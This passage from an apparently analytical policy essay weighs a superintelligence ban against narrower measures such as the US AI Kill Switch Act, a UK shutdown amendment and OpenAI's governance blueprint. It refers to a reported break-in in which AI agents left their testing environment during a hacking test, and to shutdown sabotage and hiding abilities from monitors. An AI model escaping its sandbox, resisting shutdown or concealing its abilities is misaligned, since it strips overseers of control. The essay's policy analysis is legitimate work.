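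People disagree about almost every input. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases would use the bottom rows, while someone who thinks clinical trials and hospital budgets will hold medicine back, whatever AI discovers, would use the top ones. If specialised AI can supply most of the benefits, *f* is small, because it counts only the benefits a ban would take away.

How much a ban would reduce the risk is even more uncertain. A high risk does not justify a ban unless the ban would reduce it. If the risk is 5 percent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and a ban removed a fifth of it, the risk would fall by one percentage point. That would not justify a 20-year ban if the forbidden AI would prevent a tenth of deaths. If the risk were Amodei's 25 percent, which also covers outcomes other than extinction, and a ban halved it, the reduction of 12.5 points would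 justify every delay in the table except the longest one in the bottom row. A ban that moved the work to careless developers, or ended in a sudden jump, might not reduce the risk.

Banning AI could also leave other dangers in place. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all such viruses, and mentions asteroid strikes as another threat. If a ban removed three points of risk from AI but left one point of pandemic risk that AI would have removed, it would reduce total risk by only two points.

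The result also depends on what the formula counts. It gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. Extinction would cut short many more young lives than an ordinary year does, so counting years of life would favour the ban. Counting the people who would never be born would favour it far more, and could justify a long delay for a tiny cut in risk. The formula also leaves out the illness and poverty that more capable AI might relieve, and counting those would weigh against the ban.

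The real disagreement between Castro and the campaigners is over the second input, and better evidence on it would be more useful than my own reading of the table.

### What the narrower measures would stop

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of the alternatives to a ban, because it happened during a company's own testing of an unreleased model.

| Measure | What it would stop | What it would miss |
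|---|---|---|
| Enforcing existing law | Fraud, hacking and theft for which someone is legally responsible | Harm that nobody intended, and any disaster too large to punish afterwards |
| Licensing before release | The sale of a model that fails its tests | Training, and use inside the company |
| House "kill switch" bill | Continued use of a model after a serious incident | Most incidents during testing |
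| ControlAI's British amendment | A catastrophic attack on British networks involving widely available AI | Unreleased models, and data centres abroad |
| Casar's ban on self-improvement | AI research that runs largely without people | Superintelligence that human researchers build, and hacking by existing models |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release of a leading model without a government evaluation, in most cases | Any release the company insists on |
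| Pacing | Some of the pressure to skip safety work | The end point, which stays legal |

In a column for Townhall, Sam Raus argues that policymakers should regulate what AI does and ignore how intelligent it is. If an AI system hacks a network or commits fraud, prosecutors should enforce the laws against hacking and fraud, and legislators should fill any gaps with narrow rules. Legislators would then not need to define superintelligence. But the main American hacking law punishes intentional intrusion, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Existing laws also mostly apply after harm has occurred, which would be too late to prevent extinction.

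### Two kill switches

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use it, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. These incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a system hiding its abilities from those monitoring it. A company could challenge an order in a federal appeals court.

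Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. That seems unfair, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a better objection in the same article, that companies might treat the legal minimum as enough and stop competing on safety.

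The bill might not have covered the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the break-in was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable defence.

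The bill may also fail to cover new models at first. It applies to a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a model released in March would not be covered until at least the following January, however dangerous it was. The Secretary must update the bill's definitions every year and could correct this then.

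The British amendment has a similar gap. Under UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), ministers could receive the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system if an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and this had created a catastrophic risk. The AI must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so the power would not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a London laboratory.

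The amendment restrains ministers better than ControlAI's later bill does. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate. A company subjected to the related enforcement powers could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates its case when it says that the amendment defines superintelligence and could be the first law to do so. The words it quotes come from a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months, and no power or penalty depends on them. The Commons debated the amendment alongside many others on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed emergency shutdown powers in the Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill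 switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

### A ban on self-improvement alone

Casar's "skinny bill" would go further than a kill switch, because it would forbid a kind of research before anything went wrong. It also looks more like a pause than like the permanent ban in the September bill. In the interview that Reason cites, Casar said that self-improvement should not continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a similar bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties.

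A rule like this targets the route to superintelligence that leaves people the least time to react. Unlike a full ban, it would let human researchers keep improving general-purpose models, so the public would keep most of the benefits. That advantage has shrunk, though, now that AI does so much of the leading companies' research. The rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents were trying to pass a hacking test, not to build better AI.

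### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) calls self-improvement potentially the defining safety challenge of the coming decade. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, develop ways to track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies would share their figures with CAISI, and independent assessors would check those figures and examine how companies use powerful models internally.

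OpenAI's plan would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Larkspur could therefore read a report that its successor model was dangerous, publish the findings with a reply, and release the model the same day, though it would risk lawsuits if the model then did serious harm. Anthropic's proposal would let the government stop a model that failed.

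In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) finds that much of the plan depends on methods nobody has invented. There is no agreed way to measure self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint never defines "severe risk". OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53, which is already in force. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI was ready, companies would for a time face neither state nor federal rules on those risks.

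### Do partial measures help?

Miotti argues that slowing down leaves the extinction threat in place. The same objection applies to every measure in the table, because each would leave some legal way to build superintelligence. If nobody can control it, a company that obeyed all the rules could still cause a catastrophe.

ControlAI is more flexible in practice than this argument implies. It helped write the British amendment, and *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists it among the House bill's supporters. Backing a partial measure as a first step is consistent with seeking a ban.

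Defenders of partial measures can say that such measures might pass soon. The House bill has sponsors from both parties, and Lieu, whom Democrats elected to their House leadership in November, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. A ban passed before 2029 would probably be vetoed. Partial measures could also give legislators information they need to decide on a ban. The House bill would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and to preserve the model and its records after a shutdown order. One disclosure can lead to others, as when OpenAI's prompted Anthropic's review.

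How long to wait for such information depends on how dangerous waiting is. Suppose a legislator thinks a 20-year ban is equally likely to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points or not at all, and that it would do other harm equivalent to 1.5 points. Banning now looks worthwhile, because the average cut is five points. But there is an even chance that the ban would do that harm without reducing the risk. If a year of reports could settle the question, waiting would avoid 0.75 points of harm on average, so it would be the better choice only if the extra year of development added less than 0.75 points of risk.

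A year of reports would settle little if companies had to report only on the models they sell. The most capable models are often still inside the laboratory, where they are used for AI research. The House bill's exemption for structured testing would leave out some of the most useful evidence. OpenAI's blueprint would similarly limit incident reports to deployed models, although its independent assessments would cover activity inside the companies. Congress could require companies to promptly report serious incidents in testing and internal use, and protect those that come forward.
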